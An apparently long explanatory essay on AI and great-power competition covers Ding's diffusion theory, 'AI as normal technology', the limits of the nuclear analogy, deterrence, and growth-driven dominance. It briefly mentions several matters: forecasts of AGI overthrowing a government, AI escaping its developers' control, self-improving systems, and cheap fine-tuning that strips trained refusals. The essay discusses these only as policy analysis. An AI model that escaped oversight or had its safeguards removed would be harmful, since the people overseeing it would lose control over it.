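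*Engines of Power* also contains evidence that better fits the superweapon framing. British codebreakers decrypted German diplomatic messages during the First World War, which led to the leak of the Zimmermann telegram. According to one assessment that Ding and Dafoe quote, radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines. Electricity was then still spreading through the armed forces, a process Ding and Dafoe do not consider complete until the Second World War. A technology can therefore take decades to spread and still have a few uses with large strategic effects in the meantime. Someone who expects AGI to produce a decisive cyberweapon could accept almost everything Ding and Dafoe write about electricity.

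### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is good at producing new technology but much worse at spreading it. His example is the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Analysts overestimated its scientific and technological strength because they looked mainly at its innovations, and he thinks they are making the same mistake with China.

In his testimony to the US Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) measured the diffusion deficit using the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators. He classed some indicators as innovation, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and others as diffusion, such as the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world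 rankings within each category.

| Average world ranking (lower is better) | Innovation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China was almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind on diffusion. This measure is crude because the result depends on which indicators Ding put in which category, and an average of rankings does not show how far apart two countries are in practice. But other figures also suggested that China was behind on diffusion. In 2018 American firms used cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 Chinese ones.

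These numbers are old, and some of Ding's judgements about Chinese AI soon went out of date. He told the senators that China trailed its competitors in large language models by years, not months. In a later essay, he reported that some Chinese models were beating their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. Chinese labs could catch up in models without closing the diffusion deficit, and he still saw a deficit in April 2025, partly because many Chinese companies did not use cloud services. Anyone applying his measure to China in late 2026 would need to recalculate it.

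### Where the theory is incomplete

Drezner finds Ding's argument persuasive about the past but not much help to a government today, because a general-purpose technology is much harder to identify before it has transformed an economy than afterwards. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. He also cites a study of job advertisements in which machine learning looked more like a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain did.

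Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics. Spreading a technology creates winners and losers, and the losers may resist. Wei and Solingen would like Ding to say in advance which training institutions work, because he tends to identify good ones by looking at countries where adoption succeeded. This makes the theory harder to test, since any country that adopted quickly will seem to have had the right institutions. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact arrangements, but suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to new demand for engineers.

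In the superweapon debate, the most important limit of Ding's argument is one he stated himself. He said in his Senate testimony that it was about economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security, and he listed military power among the areas where it might be right to put innovation first. His cases therefore cannot rule out a decisive weapon, but they do count against the idea that the country with the best AI laboratory will automatically have the strongest economy.

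Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. Ding's reply does not address this. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or train an electrician, but the AGI in Mitre's example, equal to a million excellent programmers, could write the software that connects it to a company's systems and perhaps teach the staff to use it. Engineers are the scarce resource in Ding's theory, so a machine that could do their work would remove much of the reason diffusion is slow. The country with the best AI might then also spread it fastest, unless rivals with few engineers could buy or copy the same models.

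Some of the delay would probably remain. Ding cites a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone on why companies there were not really using large models. The models performed poorly on specific industrial tasks, adapting them took a lot of labour and computing, and companies could not verify and compare the results. Better AI could do much of the adapting itself, but a company would still have to try a system for a while to find out whether it helped. China's large state-owned companies have also hesitated to use cloud services because they worry about data security, and more programmers would not remove that worry. A manufacturer that wanted the full benefit might also have to replace its machinery, as factory owners did a century ago. Ding's estimate of decades may turn out to be about right for manufacturing but much too long for software, and hacking, the use of AI that matters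 most to the superweapon argument, is mostly software.

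## Why do defenders of "AI as normal technology" reject the arms race?

Narayanan and Kapoor take Ding's argument a step further. If a country gains from AI mainly by using it well, then reaching AGI a few months before a rival is worth little, so there is little reason to race. They set out the general view in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, and applied it to the United States and China a month later in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

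### What slows AI down

Narayanan and Kapoor think a different factor limits each of their four stages, so a breakthrough in one does not automatically speed up the others. Narayanan illustrates the stages with AI programming tools in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation for the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | The cost of computing, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
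| Innovation | An AI code editor | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning to use the tool, avoid its risks and change old habits |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms and changing laws and norms |

The limit on innovation is the least obvious. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let developers drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of testing only so far, and the process took more than two decades. Hospitals were similarly disappointed by software from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software's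 inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and it looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Both examples come from work where an error harms whoever deploys the system. The limit is much weaker where failure does the deployer little harm. A hacker who tries a thousand attacks and fails at 999 of them may have lost very little.

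Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy it, rather than when a laboratory develops it. They think this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A government that agreed would pay less attention to who has trained the best model and more to how its hospitals, firms and ministries use the models already available.

### The case against racing

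Narayanan and Kapoor's first argument against a race between states is that no one can keep AI research secret. Hundreds of thousands of people have the skills to do it, and they work in private companies, not government laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect countries to advance at roughly the same pace. They blame the comparison with nuclear weapons for analysts' surprise in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up faster than expected. At the time, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones.

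This is good evidence against a lead lasting decades. Aschenbrenner also thinks secrets are leaking, but he treats this as a reason to lock down the laboratories. A laboratory would have to hide only the few recent results that put it ahead, not everything that hundreds of thousands of people know. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore overstate how hard it would be to protect a lead of a few months.

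Defenders define an AI arms race as competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight and control, so that careful ones lose out to careless ones. On this definition, a country would be racing if it rushed AI into its banks and power stations before it was safe. They saw no such rush in 2025, because American and Chinese rhetoric was about developing models rather than deploying them. It was also unclear whether the rivalry had slowed regulation, since American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them.

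Narayanan and Kapoor use examples from industry to explain why countries would not rush AI. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators cut corners on safety because other people suffered the consequences. Customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. These races to cut corners ended once regulators made the companies pay for their failures. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

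A country that adopts unsafe AI bears the harm itself. If its hospitals use a bad diagnostic system, its own patients suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with nuclear technology. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the risk of accidents at power stations fell on people living nearby, many of whom objected. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that its AI industry could win abroad, but they saw no sign of this.

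The harm from reckless deployment can cross borders. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached much of Europe, and faulty software can spread abroad more easily than fallout. Still, the country that deploys a system will usually suffer first and most, which is enough to discourage recklessness.

### Why they prefer resilience to nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject nonproliferation, in which they include export controls on chips, licences to develop powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that governments could enforce it. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state. As training became cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more data centres.

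They also think nonproliferation would do harm even if governments could enforce it. Fewer companies would offer powerful models, so more products would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all. Something like this happened in the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that worms written for it could spread widely. A government that relied on restricting access would have few other defenses if someone leaked a model or found a cheap way to train an equivalent. Only researchers inside a few companies could study the most capable models for safety problems.

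Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A government makes misuse less damaging instead of trying to keep a capability away from everyone who might misuse it. For AI-written phishing emails, that means better email filters, browser protections and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials.

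Some of these measures would be dangerous if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about superintelligence. Encouraging open-weight models gives more defenders access to good tools, but nobody could withdraw the models if they proved uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, updates the argument. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is so hard to get. Defenders of "AI as normal technology" see no such physical bottleneck in AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to chips as the bottleneck. Chips do limit who can train the largest models, but running a model that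 someone else has published takes far fewer of them.

Their view of chip controls has softened. In 2025 they included the controls in a list of nonproliferation policies they wanted governments to reject. In 2026 they called them a "modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, though they still doubted that the controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They thought openly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier.

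They also conceded that the US government has done little to build resilience. Doing so would require it to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This is a serious practical weakness, because their alternative to nonproliferation depends on the government building that resilience.

### The cases the essay leaves out

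Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a large gap in their argument. Their 2025 essay excludes military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. The essay's discussion of arms races is about accidents, so it also leaves out cyberattacks on foreign countries.

The superweapon argument is mostly about these cases. Perry World House's sceptical commentary *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* cites Aschenbrenner's expectation that AGI will be able to overthrow the US government. It also cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which defence officials worry that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Someone who believed either forecast could still agree with all of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about hospitals and cars.

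Their main reason for expecting no race also fails when a state builds a system to hurt another country, because the attacker then gets the benefit and its enemy suffers most of the harm. The comparison with nuclear power is therefore reassuring only to people who already think that AI's most important strategic uses will be civilian.

*AGI is not a milestone* rejects the idea that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also denies that a lead of a few months would be critical, arguing that great-power competition depends on which country spreads AI more effectively. This is a good answer about economic power, but it does not address the disabling cyberattack that Aschenbrenner imagines, because an attacker would not need to spread the technology through its economy first.

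The omission may matter less for most military uses of AI, which may also be slow to spread. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, argued in an article published by CNAS (2021) that the arms race label did not match reality, although states were clearly competing to develop and adopt AI for military use. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, he says that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US Department of Defense's budget and that the real competition is over which organisational cultures can successfully adopt the technology. But he expects adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, because physical logistics do not hold it back.

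Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, predicts that AI will profoundly change what determines military power. But he thinks much will depend, for the United States and Europe, on whether they can reverse the severe decline of their defence and industrial sectors. Many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could therefore still occur in war.

### The replies and the authors' answers

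Several critics accept the economic half of the argument. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But the blogger objects to the word "normal" because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

The journalist Thompson (2026) agrees in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI has so far affected jobs as an ordinary general-purpose technology would, with average growth and low unemployment. But AI models also develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee, for example in hacking and biology. Thompson thinks this makes AI abnormal and justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

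Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their May 2026 essay that their safety argument had never depended on slow diffusion. They agreed that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, but said that what matters is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They expect defenders to do well in the end, partly because of the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems.

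The history also includes a painful period when 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. They now accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox, which suggests that years of automated testing had missed many that AI can find. OpenAI limits the model to approved customers, which gives defenders a head start.

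This makes it harder for the authors to dismiss short leads. In the same essay, they welcomed voluntary testing of models before release because it could give defenders more time to prepare. If a few months is enough time for defenders to repair important systems, it may also be enough for a hostile state to break into them. The authors could reply, as Fearon does, that a nuclear power would recover from a cyberattack, but they do not make that argument.

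The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, thinks his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor depends on whether AI can improve itself, and he was surprised that they had written so little about it. They answered in their September 2025 guide that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design.

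The argument that AI will be adopted slowly works well for hospitals, where an AI system would still need patients' data, doctors' trust and a regulator's permission. It gives less support to the defenders' claim that rivals will keep up, since automated research might widen a lead faster than rivals could copy it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they could be wrong about this and called for early warning systems.

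In April 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used *AI as Normal Technology* to introduce CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers test AI on long, messy tasks in the real world. In the first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, making two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The researchers also plan to test the automation of AI research. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google for claiming that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, since the prompt was thousands of lines long. Even so, they accepted mounting evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

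Defenders of "AI as normal technology" are still not convinced that AI can do research by itself. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies. Two cases are few, and someone who favours a race could accept the result and still expect automated research within a few years.

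## Which properties of nuclear weapons does AGI share, and which does it lack?

The dispute over whether chips could do for AI what uranium does for the bomb concerns only one property of nuclear weapons, their need for rare materials. AGI might share some of the others. A state either has the bomb or does not, and other countries can usually tell. The bomb is hard to copy and has few uses besides war. Governments build it, and it does the same damage whoever drops it. Each of these properties affects a different part of strategy.

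### A threshold that rivals can see

Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) calls this binary value, and cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a sign of how much a first weapon matters. The paper instead compares AI to aircraft carriers and combustion engines, which become more useful as they get better. On that view, a country whose models are slightly worse than its rival's is only slightly disadvantaged, so it has little reason to take great risks to come first.

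A threshold would justify taking much greater risks to cross it or to stop a rival from crossing it. Horowitz and Kahn admit that superintelligence might create one by giving its builder a lasting advantage, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their argument works well for current models but does not rule out Aschenbrenner's prediction. It does show that even a real threshold need not bring domination, since a few bombs help North Korea deter an invasion but do not let it dominate other countries.

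In 1949 the United States learned from air samples that the Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters in the days and weeks after the test, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw other intelligence.

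An AI system would leave no such trace in the air. The essay argues that neither side would likely know exactly when a rival had reached superintelligence or when the rival's AI had begun to improve itself. People might accept only gradually that superintelligence had arrived, as the disagreement over OpenAI's "AGI era" suggests. A government that had promised to act when a rival reached one of these points might act on a false alarm, or too late.

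A nuclear test also proves to other states that the weapon works. Proving that an AI system could disable a country's networks would be harder, because a demonstration would show the victim which flaws to repair. A state might therefore have a powerful cyberweapon but be unable to use it as a threat.

### Scarce materials and easy copies

Both technologies need scarce physical inputs. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI developers need advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, wrote that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. The chip supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia dominates chip design, Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

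Horowitz and Kahn still do not think controlling chips can limit the spread of AGI the way controlling uranium limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Chips are also harder to detect because they are not radioactive, as Hatz notes in her review of work on the nuclear comparison. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls delay competitors, and that governments should decide how to use the extra time.

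Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The separation is less clear than they suggest, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. No similar measurement exists for AI, because the same system could help chemists design drugs and help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

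The biggest difference is how easily each can be copied. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers in Hatz's review, describes how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium and build the weapon. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero note that further training can remove these safeguards cheaply. The length of a lead in AI may therefore depend more on how well a few companies secure their computers than on how long a rival would need to repeat their work.

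### Forty-nine months and a few months

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the American test of July 1945. AI developers have been catching up much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind, and in 2026 that openly available models were a few months behind at most.

These gaps measure different things. The nuclear figure is the time between two countries' first tests of the same kind of weapon. The AI figures are rough judgements of how long one group of models takes to match another, and they depend on the tasks chosen. A model might match last spring's best model on programming tests and still be much worse at working on its own for a week.

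The nuclear gap also applied to one rival, whereas the gap estimated for open-weight models applies to anyone with enough chips to run them. China's best unpublished model might be closer to the frontier than open-weight models are. But the American lead could also be longer than estimated, because American companies may keep their best models from general release, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber.

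Catching up in AI can also bring benefits sooner than catching up in nuclear weapons did. After its first test, the Soviet Union still had to build more bombs and the means to deliver them, so it took longer than the 49 months between the first American and Soviet tests to become an equal. A country that downloads a model can run many copies at once, if it has the chips.

A lead of a few months may also matter more in AI. Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence would make military progress at least ten times faster. At ten times the speed, a lead of about five months would contain as much progress as the 49 months of American nuclear monopoly. Without that speedup, it would contain only five months of ordinary progress. The short lags we see today are therefore good evidence that competitors will soon match a released model, but weaker evidence about a secret system that improves itself.

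The United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. It proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control fissionable materials and all dangerous nuclear activities, but it could not force the Soviet Union, its main rival, to accept. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. A defender of the superweapon framing could reply that the early American arsenal was small and that AGI would be more useful than a few bombs. Even so, having a weapon first does not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage.

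### Private builders and many uses

The scientists of the Manhattan Project worked for a government that kept them in isolation, but companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A president who wanted to keep AGI secret would first need to control companies whose income depends on customers using it.

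In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point, the concentration of power in a few people. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can make decisions that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would come later, when other people misuse a model the company has released. But members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch first, and Gibbons sees similar concern about leaving AI to a few executives.

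LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the nuclear policy podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. This makes sense if companies build AI, because a government can hardly promise a rival that it will limit a technology it does not control. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

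AI is much harder to give up than nuclear weapons because it has many other uses. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so a country can renounce the bomb without losing much else. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay (published in Russian translation by Minval Politika), two critics of the nuclear analogy write that Sweden and Switzerland dropped their weapons programmes because of the cost. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and access to markets. Cost is a weak reason to abandon a technology that companies expect to make money from. A government that gave up advanced AI for security would also give up better software, medicine and factories.

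### Certain damage and uncertain power

A nuclear bomb destroys a city whether or not the country that drops it has good engineers, modern factories or many graduates. Everyone could see the effect at Hiroshima, and the political consequences, including Japan's surrender, followed quickly. Most of AGI's effects would come only as people and organisations adopted it. The bomb can therefore help a poor country resist a rich one, while AGI would probably favour countries that already have chips, power stations and skilled people.

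Cyberattacks are the main exception, but they are less predictable than a nuclear explosion, since the attacker cannot be sure which systems will fail. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI's harms to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. Nuclear winter would follow from a long chain of effects on the climate and food supplies, and the commentary describes a similar chain in disinformation, polarisation and distrust. This comparison fits damage that builds up in a society better than it fits a deliberate attack on a rival's power grid.

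A state also gains little from more warheads once it can be sure of destroying an attacker in return. Klyman and Piliero say that AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, including that its advantages do not plateau. A government could decide that it had enough warheads, but it is hard to say how much AI would be enough.

### Would AGI have its own second strike?

Nuclear deterrence became stable when each side had weapons that could survive the other's first strike. Pimpale dates this logic to the late 1950s. If an attacker has only a 1% chance of disarming its enemy, a first strike makes sense only if winning is worth 99 times the damage from retaliation, even ignoring any other losses from the attempt. Neither side gains by going first, so neither has to fear an imminent attack, and both can wait in a crisis.

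The threat of retaliation created stability by removing the reason for a deliberate nuclear attack, but it could not rule out mistakes. A *Foreign Affairs* article describes how close the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came to nuclear war. American officers planned an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence on the island, and a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo.

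Countries with AGI might also deter each other by threatening to retaliate. Hatz cites a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. For this to work as nuclear deterrence does, the ability to retaliate has to survive the first attack. A state could easily hide copies of a model's weights, but the data centres needed to run large numbers of them are hard to hide because they are big, fixed and use a lot of electricity. In this respect they are more like missile silos than submarines. After an attack, a state might still have its model but be unable to use it at scale.

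Mutual assured destruction lets both sides wait, since they can still retaliate after an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that waits too long loses its chance to sabotage its rival. If it cannot tell how close its rival is to dominance, it has a reason to strike early, which would be dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage alone would keep both sides from trying for dominance.

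Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* uses game theory to compare the Cold War with the AI race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks this is how the Cold War became stable. He thinks AI is more like Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. If neither swerves, both crash, which in the AI race could mean extinction.

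The comparison with the game of Chicken holds only if the racers believe that AI might escape their control. Otherwise, each will expect to win by continuing to race. Kluth borrows his image of brinkmanship from Thomas Schelling, who was writing about nuclear rivals, so the Cold War was a game of Chicken too. Weapons that could survive a first strike made it less dangerous because each government could see what it would lose in a nuclear war.

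There is no agreement yet on what a crash in AI would look like. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. Existing nuclear arsenals would still deter a country with AGI from invading its rivals, but they would do little to stop a race for AGI.

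### What nuclear history is good for

The critics' strongest objection is that comparing AGI to nuclear weapons raises false hopes about control. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They prefer standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which manage technologies that are already widespread.

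The *Foreign Affairs* article adds that the nuclear regime was less successful than people remember. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built the bomb, and China and France joined the non-proliferation treaty only in 1992. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) worries that such comparisons are comforting because we already know that the nuclear arms race ended without a war, but nobody knows how the AI race will end.

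Defenders of the comparison often focus less on uranium. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Foreign Policy* that AI is more like nuclear weapons than electrification because both pose systemic risks, require coordination, and began with brinkmanship, speculation and weak institutions. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, calls for strategic doctrine and arms control like those he credits with stabilising the Cold War.

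The critics' point about uranium matters for Ferguson's proposal, because rivals will not sign an arms control treaty unless they can check that the other side is keeping it. It does not rebut Chakravorti's argument, because two very different technologies can put governments in a similar position.

Hatz's review of 43 academic and policy works helps explain why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. Most writers who discuss an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, stress how badly the model fits, because software is hard to monitor and changes quickly. Hatz sees this as a benefit of the comparison, since people learn about AI by seeing why a nuclear policy would fail for it.

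Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can also lead to new ideas that don't depend on AI resembling a bomb. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty of patent races. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and the risk is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

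Her evidence probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is, because she excluded works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case in enough depth or that make no recommendations. Someone who thought there was nothing to learn from nuclear history would have been unlikely to write a paper that qualified. The review shows that researchers have found many uses for the analogy, but it doesn't show that governments would make better decisions by relying on it.

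Nuclear experience may help most with verification. Baker, whose study Hatz also includes, thinks inspectors could manage verification if they focused on chips and developed their methods early. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also recommends starting the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and warns against planning only for the worst case.

Some agreements need much less inspection because they limit what countries do rather than what they own. Klyman and Piliero give the example of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres at sea without giving up any ships. They suggest that states could similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

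## Could AI make one state dominant through economic growth alone?

Some researchers combine the superweapon and general-purpose technology framings. They accept that AI's effects will come from wide use, but think it could be so productive that one country would outgrow the rest of the world combined. That country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. CNAS also lists economic growth among five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China.

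### Why growth might speed up

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, uses this one:

Y = K^α × [X × (H + ηA)]^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and X is the level of technology. H is the number of human workers, A is the number of AI workers, and η is how much one AI worker produces compared with one human worker. Sytsma sets α, the share of output that goes to capital, at 0.3.

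Today AI and robots do little of the work that people do, and a country cannot manufacture people. If it doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only about 23%. If AI and robots could do everything people do, the country could build workers as well as machines. Once humans made up a tiny part of the workforce, doubling both would double output, and the country could reinvest the extra output in doubling them again.

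This gives fast but steady growth. Growth accelerates if the country also spends some of its output on research that raises X, because a bigger economy can then pay for faster innovation. Davidson's earlier *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defined explosive growth as 30% a year, ten times the world average since 1900. At that rate the world economy would double every two or three years.

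To show why acceleration favours the leader, Davidson uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one bloc produces 60 units and grows at 6%, while another produces 40 and grows at 4%. After about 17 years, the larger economy's output becomes infinite in the formula, while the smaller one's has only tripled. In reality, growth would slow at some physical limit, but by then the larger bloc might account for nearly all output.

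### How long would it take?

The arithmetic is simpler if one country just grows faster than the others by a constant amount:

time = ln(target ratio / starting ratio) / growth gap

Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, or one-third as much as the rest of the world produces. To reach 90%, it would have to produce nine times as much as the rest of the world, which means multiplying that ratio by 27. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of 27, about 3.3, divided by the gap in annual growth rates. If the United States grew 10 percentage points faster than the rest of the world, it would take about 33 years.

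| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 90% | Years from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 165 | 110 |
| 3.8 | 29 | 87 | 58 |
| 10 | 11 | 33 | 22 |
| 30 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

The growth gap matters far more than the exact starting share. Starting from 26% instead would shorten the longest wait by about three years. The 3.8-point gap comes from a RAND model of 2025 to 2045, in which embracing autonomous AI agents adds that much to growth. That would be a large boost for one economy, but it would produce dominance only after most of a century, and only if no other country adopted the agents.

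### The industrial explosion

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether growth could be fast enough to shorten this to a few years. They describe three phases of an "industrial explosion", in which automated industry builds more automated industry. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision.

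*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates how fast the second phase could go. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It finds that if machines replaced every worker, the economy could double its physical output about once a year with 2017 production methods. Allowing for the time it takes to build things, the doubling time is still under two years.

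The speed comes mostly from reinvestment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. A robot could be a very good investment by comparison. If it cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Input-output tables have a good record in ordinary economies. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to project America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. But no one has tested them on an economy without workers. Binder's result also depends on AGI controlling robots well enough to do every job in construction, machining and assembly.

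Even on his assumptions, the boom would start slowly, because the factories that make robots do not exist yet. He expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

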